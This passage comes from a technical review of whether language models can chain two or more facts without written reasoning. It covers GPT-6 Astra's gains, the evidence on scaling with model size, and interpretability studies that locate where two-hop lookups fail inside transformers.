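| The same, but describing Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Adding Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact, cut Astra's accuracy by about two thirds, so Astra seems to be limited here more by the number of hops than by its knowledge. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

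That estimate is rougher than Greenblatt's figures. Asking one question 50 times shows how consistently a model answers it, not how many questions of that length it could answer. The shared ending also makes the answers easier to guess. Most surnames have four to ten letters, so only about seven elements are likely answers, and Astra's 20% (4 correct out of 20) may be no better than guessing.

A model might also skip part of the chain. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so Astra could think of a likely airport without working out the part about rivers. But a longer description of the city made the question harder, which shouldn't have happened if Astra always skipped that part. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps on some questions but thinks it unlikely for most. Astra is also unlikely to have seen the answers to many of the questions in training, because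 Subramani invented those questions for the test.

Two other tests show a large improvement, though neither clearly measures recall of pretrained facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of chained lookups with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. This score isn't comparable to the near-zero results on Greenblatt's four-hop questions, because looking things up in a prompt is much easier than recalling them. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* gave models long sequences of arithmetic steps and asked for the final value. Astra could handle sequences about four times as long as Sol. Some of this came from statistical tricks that predicted the result without doing every step, but Astra still outperformed every other model tested by a factor of about three on versions designed to defeat those tricks.

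The time-horizon post also estimates how long a task, measured by the time a person would need, Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is roughly 15 to 40 minutes, against about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes. These numbers are very uncertain, because Astra did so well on the existing tasks that the researchers had to add ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assume it would fail them all. Astra also finds chains of facts much harder than the estimate implies. Subramani thinks that someone who knew the relevant facts could answer the questions Astra gets wrong in under two minutes.

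Filler still helps Astra on some tasks. Counting to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. But on another benchmark, counting to ten lowered its score by about 14 percentage points.

The reason for Astra's improvement is uncertain. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about its use of a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers more than once. In a small model that Raschka uses to explain the idea, the text passes through 22 layers twice, which gives the model the depth of 44 layers without extra parameters. Looping could be especially useful for chains of facts. A model may identify the bridge entity only after it has passed the layers that store the next fact, and a second pass would let it use those layers again.

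Subramani favors this explanation. OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Both could be true, since a second pass through the layers only doubles the depth. Settling the question would require a version of Astra trained without the loop, which only OpenAI could build.

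## Does accuracy rise with model size?

Larger models are better at acting on a single learned statement in some experiments, but the evidence doesn't establish how fast they improve. It shows much less improvement in combining two facts. In a review of related work, Imran and colleagues write that accuracy at deductive out-of-context reasoning improves "log-linearly with the number of model parameters", meaning that it rises with the logarithm of the parameter count. They didn't test this themselves but cite the chatbot experiments of Berglund and colleagues and the study by Yang and colleagues in which models are prompted for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Both studies report improvement with size, but neither describes it as log-linear.

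### What the claim predicts

As a formula, the claim is

accuracy = a + b log10(N),

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of percentage points gained each time N grows tenfold, and a sets the height of the line. With a = −80 and b = 10, for example:

| Parameters | log10(N) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 | 10% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 20% |
| 100 billion | 11 | 30% |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 40% |

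Each step adds 10 points, but the first step takes 9 billion extra parameters and the last takes 900 billion. At best, the formula describes a middle range of model sizes, because it gives an accuracy of zero at 100 million parameters and would give more than 100% at a large enough size.

### Three quantities behind one score

A two-hop score can rise because the model knows more facts, is better at applying them, or combines them more often. These three factors could grow at different rates, and some might not grow at all.

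Differences in knowledge alone can have a large effect on accuracy. If two models both have a composition rate of 50%, but one knows half the facts of each kind and the other knows 90%, they would score about 12% and 40%.

Knowledge probably grows with model size. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) cites a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters could store ten times as many facts.

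This alone could produce a log-linear curve. Suppose a test draws on a million facts, where the second most famous fact comes up half as often as the first, the third comes up a third as often, and so on. A model that knows the 1,000 most famous facts would answer 52% of the questions. Knowing 10,000 would raise this to 68%, and knowing 100,000 to 84%. Each tenfold increase in knowledge adds 16 percentage points, with no change in the model's ability to reason. So even a straight line on a test about real-world facts would not show that reasoning improves with size.

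Experiments with synthetic facts mostly avoid this problem because researchers can check that models of every size have learned the same facts. In the chatbot experiments, even the smallest GPT-3 model could recall the descriptions.

### Acting on one statement

Berglund and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on the seven invented chatbots, with both paraphrases and auxiliary demonstrations in the training data. Average accuracy rose at every step, but most of the individual tasks did not follow the average:

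| | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven chatbots | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% |
| Quokka (fixed sentence) | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Aardvark (calling codes) | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Raccoon (antonyms) | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Average of the other four | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 5% |

Nearly all of the two smallest models' points came from repeating Quokka's sentence, the task that requires the least deduction. Without Quokka, the average accuracies are about 2%, 2%, 18% and 25%. This looks more like an ability appearing between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters than like steady growth.

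Even the overall averages can't determine the shape of the curve. Between neighboring sizes, accuracy rose at a rate of 8, then 21, then 6 points per tenfold increase in parameters, whereas the log-linear formula requires a constant rate. The best-fitting straight line is

accuracy ≈ −80.5 + 10.6 log10(N).

Other curves also fit roughly, but they make very different predictions for larger models:

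| Curve fitted to the four averages | Largest error | Prediction for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log10(N) | 5 points | 47% |
| Power law, multiplying accuracy by 1.65 for each tenfold increase | 8 points | 62% |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 37.5% | 2 points | 37% |

The S-shaped curve fits the four points best, but it has three adjustable numbers and the others have two, so its better fit is only weak evidence for that shape. Berglund and colleagues finetuned each model three times, which reduces the noise in each average but doesn't add more model sizes.

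The shape also depends on the prompt:

| Prompt format | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% |
| Question and reply in quotation marks | 9% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| Python code | 0% | 1% | 7% | 19% |
| Python code after a worked example | 3% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

Accuracy rose most between the second and third models with the standard prompt, and between the third and fourth with quotation marks or Python code. The researchers also put a worked example before the Python code, which they hoped would hint that the model should act on the descriptions, but accuracy fell and showed almost no trend with model size.

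The LLaMA-1 results add very little because they cover only two model sizes, too few to establish a trend. On the standard prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 22% across the seven tasks, and the 13-billion-parameter model averaged about 23%. The larger model was better at repeating Quokka's sentence and at judging sentiment, but it scored 31% on antonyms, compared with 51% for the smaller model.

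Berglund and colleagues found a similar rise with size on ten other language tasks, so the rise isn't limited to the original seven. But they chose the ten tasks partly because the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 could do them well when the instructions were in the prompt. Smaller models may have lacked the skills for some of these tasks, which would make accuracy rise with size even if every model were equally good at using information from its training data.

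The experiment that required models to combine two documents is even weaker evidence that accuracy rises with model size. Its results varied more with the prompt. For chatbots other than the German-speaking one, only two prompt formats gave scores above zero, and with one of those formats only the largest model improved.

### Better skills or better access?

A chatbot score reflects both skill at the task and use of the description from training. Berglund and colleagues' tests with the description in the prompt help to separate the two. One can write

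out-of-context accuracy = in-context accuracy × access,

where access is the share of in-context performance that remains when the description is only in the training data. Suppose a small model scores 40% with the description in the prompt and 10% without it, while a large model scores 80% and 20%. Out-of-context accuracy has doubled, but access is 25% for both. The larger model is better at the tasks and no better at using what it read.

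In the experiments, in-context accuracy also rose with size, and the gap between the two scores widened between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The gap can widen without access getting worse, as in the example above, where it doubles. The ratio between the scores followed no consistent pattern, so the results don't show how much of the rise came from better access. Berglund and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with much larger models and less noisy experiments.

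The in-context scores are only a rough guide to skill. The models had not been finetuned to follow instructions, so the researchers gave them examples of other instructions being followed. A model that handled this format badly could have been more skilled than its score indicates.

### A test that requires almost no skill

The teacher profiles in *Tell, Don't Show* largely avoid the problem of skill, because a model only has to write "male" or "female". If size mainly improves skill, these results should depend on it less than the chatbot scores do. Meinke and Evans measured how far descriptions of a country's teachers shifted the odds, in nats, when the descriptions went against the pattern in the examples:

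| Test | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Extra descriptions that agree with the examples | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 1.12 |
| Prompt names the capital city | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
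| Descriptions use "men" and "women" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

The largest GPT-3 model has more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the difference in effect is small. On the original task, the smallest model's shift would raise a 20% chance of a female teacher to 25%, and the largest model's would raise it to 30%. When the training data also included accurate descriptions of countries that appeared in the examples, the effect hardly changed with size. Only the last row shows a rise at every step, and most of that rise comes before 6.7 billion parameters.

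In the Llama-2 family, the larger model showed a weaker effect in four of the five tests. Llama-2 7B also showed a stronger effect than GPT-3-175B in every test, with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. The families differ in their pretraining, and the researchers finetuned them separately, so it is unclear what outweighed the difference in size.

Because of the results in the chatbot experiments, Meinke and Evans expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, but they found no strong evidence of this. Their measure should have made a trend easier to see, since it detects changes too small to affect accuracy.

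The two studies are compatible because they test different things. The chatbot experiments test whether a model can act on a description when nothing conflicts with it. The teacher profiles measure how far a description can shift a model's behavior away from a pattern in its examples. A larger model could be better at using descriptions without being more likely to follow them when they conflict with examples.

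Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated how individual training examples influence a model's output, and their results are indirect evidence that larger models have better access to what they learned in training. According to Meinke and Evans, the examples that most influenced smaller models tended to share strings of words with the prompt, while those that most influenced larger models were more often related to it in meaning.

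This matters for deduction because a prompt may share few words with the statement it depends on, as with "Latent's AI assistant" and "Pangolin answers in German". But Grosse and colleagues estimated which texts affected an answer, not whether the answer was right or followed logically from them. A text on the same subject can be influential without containing the premise the model needs. Large models can also fail to retrieve what they have learned. Even GPT-3-175B showed no sign of being able to reverse facts it had learned in one direction.

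### The first hop improves and the second doesn't

In the second study cited for the log-linear claim, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of each hop inside Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but they didn't measure accuracy. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types.

To test the first hop, the researchers compared prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is". If the model identifies the singer, its internal state at the end of the song title should represent Stevie Wonder more strongly in the first prompt than in the second. They measured this by applying the model's final output step to the state at an earlier layer and reading off the probability of the first token of his name. In a second version, they kept the song and changed the relation, for example from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of".

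The second hop is harder to test. The researchers slightly altered the model's internal state to strengthen its recall of Stevie Wonder, then checked whether its predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Such a shift would suggest that the model was using the bridge entity to look up the next fact.

These are the shares of prompts that changed in the expected direction, at whichever layer gave the highest figure:

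| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first hop clearly improves with size, though not linearly. Most of the gain comes between 13 and 70 billion parameters, even after allowing for the bigger increase in size. The second hop doesn't improve, and the number of question types with strong evidence for it, meaning a share above 80%, fell from 10 at 7 billion parameters to 7 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion. For the first hop, with the song changed, the number rose from 18 to 25 and then 34.

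For both hops together, chance is 25%. When the researchers changed the song, the share started at 46% and didn't rise with model size. When they changed the relation, it rose from 38% to 43%. Both trends are much weaker than those for the first hop.

Yang and colleagues chose not to use accuracy as their measure, because it can't reveal the second hop when the model has the wrong answer to the single-hop question. For example, a model that is wrong about the name of Stevie Wonder's mother may still use its mistaken belief correctly. Their choice makes sense for studying the internal process, but it means the study can't show that accuracy rises log-linearly.

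The finding that the second hop doesn't improve with model size is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues tested only one possible route, at one layer and one position at a time, and a model might combine facts in some other way. They describe their results as a possible lower bound. Still, GPT-3's answers show the same pattern. Press and colleagues found that its accuracy on single-hop questions improved faster with size than its accuracy on two-hop questions, so the compositionality gap didn't shrink. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lack of improvement in the second hop could be the reason.

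*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models did only marginally better than smaller ones from the same family on the SOCRATES questions, which exclude many shortcuts. Models in the same family are usually trained more alike, so comparing them is fairer than comparing unrelated models.

### Small models that stay at 1%

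The flattest result comes from models trained from scratch. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained three sizes of GPT-2 on invented biographies and asked about people who had never appeared in text that combined two facts:

| Parameters | One-hop accuracy | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93% | 1% |
| 354 million | 94% | 1% |
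| 774 million | 94% | 1% |

All three models knew the facts about equally well, so differences in knowledge can't be hiding an effect of size on how well they combine facts. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, could answer most two-hop questions about people it had already seen in combined text, so it was large enough to give such answers. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from gaps in the training data that "no amount of parameters" can make up for.

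That conclusion goes well beyond their experiment. The largest model is only about six times the size of the smallest, and even a line as steep as the one for the chatbots would rise by only 8 points over that range. The models may also score 1% because they are all too small for the ability to appear, as the two smallest GPT-3 models were on antonyms and calling codes. But this is less likely because Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o also failed to combine the facts about Russ and Hay.

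### A model can be too large for its data

*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* reports an optimal model size that depends on the data, whereas in the log-linear formula more parameters always help. The researchers trained models from scratch on knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities connected by relations, and tested whether the models could infer missing connections from the ones they had learned. Past a certain size, models got worse at this, likely because a large model has room to memorize each connection separately and can fit the training data with less reliance on the patterns that link them. Karmim and colleagues similarly describe the result as memorized shortcuts becoming more common with scale.

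The optimal size grows with what the researchers call graph search entropy. This measures, in bits, the information in random walks through the graph, in which each step follows a randomly chosen connection. A graph with many possible paths has more of it than a graph where each step is easy to predict. The relationship is close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.85, which means that the line accounts for 85% of the variation in optimal size:

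change in optimal parameters ≈ 124 × change in graph search entropy.

For example, if a larger graph had a million more bits of entropy, the best model for it would have about 124 million more parameters.

By comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter means that storing one bit of knowledge takes half a parameter. The bits in the two figures measure different things, so the figures don't show that reasoning about facts takes about 250 times as many parameters as storing them. Allen-Zhu and Li counted the information needed to generate the facts, while graph search entropy describes random movement through a graph that already exists.

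*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* also tested the line on FB15K-237, a graph of real-world facts, and the predicted optimal size was close to the observed one. This is encouraging, but it is only one graph, and each optimum is approximate because the researchers trained only certain sizes. They propose estimating the best size for a real language model by building a knowledge graph from its entire pretraining data, but they have not done this.

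If the result holds more widely, the effect of adding parameters depends on whether the data grow too. With fixed data, accuracy would rise to a peak and then fall, which a formula of the form a + b log10(N) cannot describe. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the peak may keep shifting to larger model sizes and accuracy may appear to rise indefinitely.

### Two hops with the facts in the prompt

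In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), Allen-Zhu tested whether 64 models could answer easy two-hop questions when the prompt contained all the facts. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and each was trained from scratch on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. The prompt gave three birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three links, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then had to complete "Bob was born in the year of".

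Guessing among the three possible years scores 33.3%. No model reliably did better, with the partial exception of the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50%. A model would score 50% if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest (0.25 + 0.75 / 3 = 0.5), or if it could always rule out one wrong year and guessed between the other two. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

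This tests the chaining step on its own rather than out-of-context reasoning, but the result fits the view that small models have trouble with chaining as well as with recall. The slightly better result at 8 billion parameters could be the start of an improvement with size. Allen-Zhu thinks that larger models may well learn the skill, and that questions with more hops would need even larger models.

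But 8 billion parameters isn't a fixed threshold. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered some two-hop questions immediately when the facts about 11 couples were in its prompt. The questions were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Llama had also trained on much more text than Allen-Zhu's models and had been finetuned to follow instructions, while Allen-Zhu's models had no finetuning. Allen-Zhu's study recommends including examples of reasoning early in pretraining, which wouldn't change the parameter count.

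Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of size because it doesn't show how many layers a model has. The 8-billion-parameter models have about six times as many parameters as the smallest ones, but only 32 layers instead of 24. Most of the extra parameters make each layer wider. If the number of sequential steps limits latent reasoning, a sixfold increase in parameters may do very little to help a model reason through a chain.

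### Why newer commercial models don't settle it

The largest improvements are between generations of commercial models. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, for example, GPT-4 scored 9.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. We can't use these scores to test the log-linear formula, because OpenAI and Google haven't published the models' parameter counts.

Size alone is also unlikely to explain the gain. In the chatbot experiments, accuracy rose by 10.6 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a gain of 50 points would take about 50,000 times as many parameters. The rate need not be the same for both tasks, but it would have to be several times higher for any plausible difference in size to account for the gain.

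Developers change many things between model generations, including the training data, training length, network design and finetuning. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* shows how much some of these can matter when size stays almost the same. Adding a component that lets each token draw directly on the three before it increased the parameter count by about 0.1%. An 8-billion-parameter transformer with this component needed about 30% less training text to match an ordinary one's best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving. The paper also cites Nvidia results in which 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same amount of text differed by 3 to 7 points on a set of benchmarks, depending on which collection of web text they used. These benchmarks don't measure latent two-hop reasoning, but the results show why a newer model's higher score needn't come from extra parameters.

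If GPT-6 Astra does use a looped transformer, it also has extra depth that its parameter count wouldn't show.

Imran and colleagues conjecture that GPT-4o succeeded on one of their abduction tasks, and GPT-4o mini didn't, because GPT-4o has more parameters. OpenAI hasn't published either model's parameter count, and although it released both in the same year, their training may also have differed. On this view, out-of-context abduction is an emergent ability, which appears only in models above a certain level of capability. If deduction worked the same way, its accuracy would stay near zero and then climb, instead of following the straight line that Imran and colleagues describe.

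To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to train a series of models of many sizes on the same text with the same methods, then ask one-hop and two-hop questions about the same facts. They would also need a second series in which the amount of text grows with the model. If *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* is right, accuracy in the first series should eventually fall as the models get larger.

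## Where does a chain of facts break inside the model?

Chains seem to break most often at the second lookup. A model can identify the bridge entity and still fail to retrieve the next fact about it, which may be why only the first hop clearly improves with model size. Researchers have two main explanations for this failure. The layers that run after the model has identified the bridge entity may not store the second fact, or they may store it but receive the bridge entity in a form they can't use. Experiments with small transformers suggest that both problems occur and that fixing one isn't always enough.

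### Two lookups in one forward pass

A transformer keeps an internal state for each token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time and appears to store many of the model's facts.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To reach "Yoko Ono" by combining two facts, a model has to do three things in order:

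1. At the word "Imagine", early layers look up the performer, and the internal state there comes to represent John Lennon.
2. Attention carries this information to the last word, "is", where the model predicts what comes next.
3. Later layers look up Lennon's spouse and make "Yoko" the most likely next token.

The order in which the layers store the facts matters because the text passes through each layer only once in a forward pass. Suppose a model identifies John Lennon in layer 20 but stores the fact about his marriage in layer 10. By the time it has the name, layer 10 has already run. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes out "John Lennon", and the next forward pass can start with the name as input.

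Balesni and colleagues estimate that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, a chain's two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if models store some facts in several places. Their models scored no better than chance on Russ and Hay, which suggests that order isn't the only problem. But if finetuning put nearly all the facts in the same few layers, order alone could make almost every chain fail.

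### Reading and changing internal states

To find out which lookups take place, researchers need to read a model's internal states. A common tool is the logit lens, which Yang and colleagues used to measure how strongly Llama-2 recalled the bridge entity. It applies the model's final output step to the state at an earlier layer:

probabilities = softmax(W × Norm(x)).

Here x is the internal state, Norm rescales it, W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the lens gives "John" a high probability at the word "Imagine", the state there probably represents Lennon.

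A name can be readable in this way even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching. They replace an internal state with one from another run, let the model continue, and see whether its answer changes.

Yang and colleagues' test of the second hop combines reading a state with changing it. They scored how closely the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt about "Superstition" (p₂) matched those for the one-hop prompt about Stevie Wonder (p₁):

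consistency = −½ H(p₁, p₂) − ½ H(p₂, p₁).

H is the cross-entropy, which is high here when one set of predictions gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under the other. The researchers then calculated which small change to the internal state would most strengthen the recall of Stevie Wonder, and checked whether the same change would also raise consistency.

The 64% for Llama-2 7B is the share of prompts for which strengthening the bridge entity helped, even slightly, and doesn't show how often the model completed the second hop. Some types of question gave much clearer results. For example, when the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for the country's leader, the share was 82–89% across the three model sizes.

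The logit lens is also better at showing that a model has identified an entity than at showing when it did. When the researchers changed the song, the evidence for the first hop in Llama-2 7B was strongest in the last layer. That would be too late for a second lookup, but the lens may be bad at reading earlier layers, whose states aren't yet in the output format.

### Feeding later states back into earlier layers

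Biran and colleagues used a different tool, Patchscopes, which uses the model to translate an internal state into text. They inserted the state into a separate prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, in place of the final name. If the model then generated a description of John Lennon, they concluded that the state represented him.

They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and tested six models. For each model, they removed questions that it could answer with part of the chain missing, for example if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts:

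| Model | Bridge entity readable, right answers | Bridge entity readable, wrong answers | First layer with bridge entity, right answers | First layer with bridge entity, wrong answers | First layer with final answer, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
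| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The layer numbers are averages. In every model, the bridge entity appeared at the end of its description several layers before the answer appeared at the end of the prompt, as the two-lookup account predicts. In four of the six models, the bridge entity was nearly as readable when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so failing to identify it can't explain most of those models' errors.

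Biran and colleagues argue that failures tend to occur when the model identifies the bridge entity too late. The evidence for this is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared at a later layer when the answer was wrong, but the delay exceeded two layers only in the two Llama 3 models.

They tested this more directly with a method they call back-patching. They recorded the internal state at one layer, then ran the same prompt again and inserted that state at the same position in an earlier layer, so the layers in between processed it a second time. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32–66% of the questions a model had got wrong, depending on the model and the position.

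The researchers counted a success if at least one pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. Some pairs may have worked by luck, and nobody could know in advance which pair to use. Biran and colleagues accept that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions. It does show that the models often had everything they needed to answer. But back-patching gives a model both extra processing and renewed access to facts in its early layers, so it can't show which of the two the model lacked.

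### A chain and a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a single two-hop answer in much more detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The researchers trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku using 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognizable idea such as Texas. They then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another. One path ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to promote "Austin". They also found that the model used shortcut reasoning alongside this path.

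The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

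A direct link from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced Sacramento, so Haiku must be able to use the state to find the capital. The swap doesn't show how much the original answer depended on this route, since pushing the model strongly toward California may make it favor Sacramento even if it normally relies mostly on the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues also chose examples where their method had worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their result shows that the two-lookup route exists in a commercial model, but not how common it is.

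### Two repairs that failed

If the chain about Russ and Hay fails because the facts are in the wrong order, putting them in the right order should help. Balesni and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by finetuning only layers 0–12 on who was married to whom, and only layers 12–24 on where the spouses were born. They then trained all the layers on example two-hop questions, and repeated the sequence so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier stages.

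The model still couldn't answer new two-hop questions immediately. Its test loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages had also made it worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps, so the researchers trained another copy in the same stages without restricting the layers. That copy couldn't answer immediately either.

Their second repair rewarded the model for identifying the bridge entity. During training, they added a term to the loss:

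total loss = ordinary loss + c × bridge loss.

The bridge loss was low when the internal state in layer 10 at the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse" represented Hay. One version measured this with the logit lens, and another measured how similar the state was to Hay's embedding. Neither raised two-hop accuracy.

This second failure is less informative than it seems, because the experiment never tested whether identifying the bridge entity would be enough. The bridge loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on new ones. With the logit lens, the loss on new questions was around 10 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right name. The model had memorized the bridge entities for the training questions without learning to identify them for new ones. The researchers also point out that their reward did not encourage the model to use the bridge entity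 once it had found it.

The failure of the layer experiment is more informative, and it fits Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis that the model represents Hay differently as an output and as an input. Training put the birthplaces in later layers, but it taught those layers to respond to the word "Hay" in a question, not to the result of looking up Russ's spouse. Chain of thought would solve this by turning the output into a word the model can read back in. The researchers present this explanation as speculation and didn't test it directly.

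### What upper layers learn from single facts

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tests a related explanation in small eight-layer transformers. The researchers adapted a symbolic dataset from Boshi Wang and colleagues, with 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts. The models learned every fact individually, and 95% of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. The models couldn't use the other 5% as the second fact in a chain.

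The logit lens showed that the models identified the bridge entity by layer 5, after which the probability of the final answer began to rise. To check the first lookup, the researchers replaced the entity's representation with one from a different fact about the same entity. For example, Hay might be both Russ's spouse and someone else's neighbor. The researchers would patch the layer-5 state from the neighbor fact into a question about Russ's spouse. If the model still gave Hay's birthplace, it was representing Hay in much the same way for both facts.

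Early in training, this swap usually led to a wrong answer. It succeeded more often as training went on, and accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at about the same time. Replacing the state with random noise made the model fail, so the model was using that state to answer. By the end of training, the first lookup worked well even for facts that had appeared only on their own.

To examine the second lookup, the researchers tested how much the upper layers do when the model answers a question about a single fact. They looked for a fixed grid of numbers, W, that would predict the final state from the state at layer 5:

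final state ≈ W × state at layer 5.

This simple conversion was almost perfect for single facts, which means that layer 5 already contained the answer and the later layers only had to pass it on. The conversion was much less accurate for two-hop questions, where those layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

Blocking attention supported the same conclusion. Stopping layers 6–8 from attending to the entity in the question had little effect on single-fact questions, but stopping them from attending to the bridge entity in two-hop questions reduced accuracy almost to zero. Training on the fact that Hay was born in Showing therefore teaches the lower layers to retrieve Showing, but doesn't train the upper layers to retrieve it from Hay.

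To give the upper layers that practice, the researchers fed the internal states that represented entities and relations directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6–8 to produce the answers to single facts. This substantially improved accuracy on the chains that had failed, even though the training included no two-hop questions about the missing facts. The result is much better evidence than the linearity test alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the failure shrank.

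### Running the same layers twice

A simpler solution is to use the same layers for both lookups. In the looped version, the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so the second half of the forward pass can use every fact that the first half can. The text still passes through eight layers, so extra depth can't explain any improvement.

The paper also tried something in between, which was to train the upper layers on single facts in the form of ordinary embeddings, without sharing parameters. These are the results on new two-hop questions:

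| Training | First fact seen only alone | Second fact seen only alone | Both seen only alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | over 80% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Upper layers also trained on embeddings | about 6% | nearly 100% | about 4% |
| Looped | 97% | 97% | 84% |

The middle row helps separate the two explanations. Putting the second fact in the upper layers was enough when the first fact had already appeared in two-hop questions. When the first fact had appeared only alone, accuracy was very low, probably because its lookup didn't produce the bridge entity in the form that the upper layers had learned to use. A chain seems to need both the second fact in the upper layers and a bridge entity in a form those layers can use.

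Looping encourages both, because the layers that read words must also read the results of the first lookup. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's states at layers 1 and 5 was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model, where 1 means the states point in the same direction.

The 84% is the best of four results for chains in which both facts had appeared only on their own. The others, from a Llama-style model and from questions in natural language, ranged from 54% to 66%. An appendix reports about 60% for the original eight-layer looped model, and a four-layer version reached only around 10%.

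*DiscoLoop* uses a harder test and finds that looping alone can leave most of the problem unsolved. It trained a looped transformer on facts about two separate groups of 500 invented entities, but on two-hop questions about only one group. The model correctly answered 71% of new questions about that group and 8% about the other. The second figure may be so much lower than in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* because *DiscoLoop* held out a whole group. In the other paper, the facts that never appeared in chains were scattered among thousands that did.

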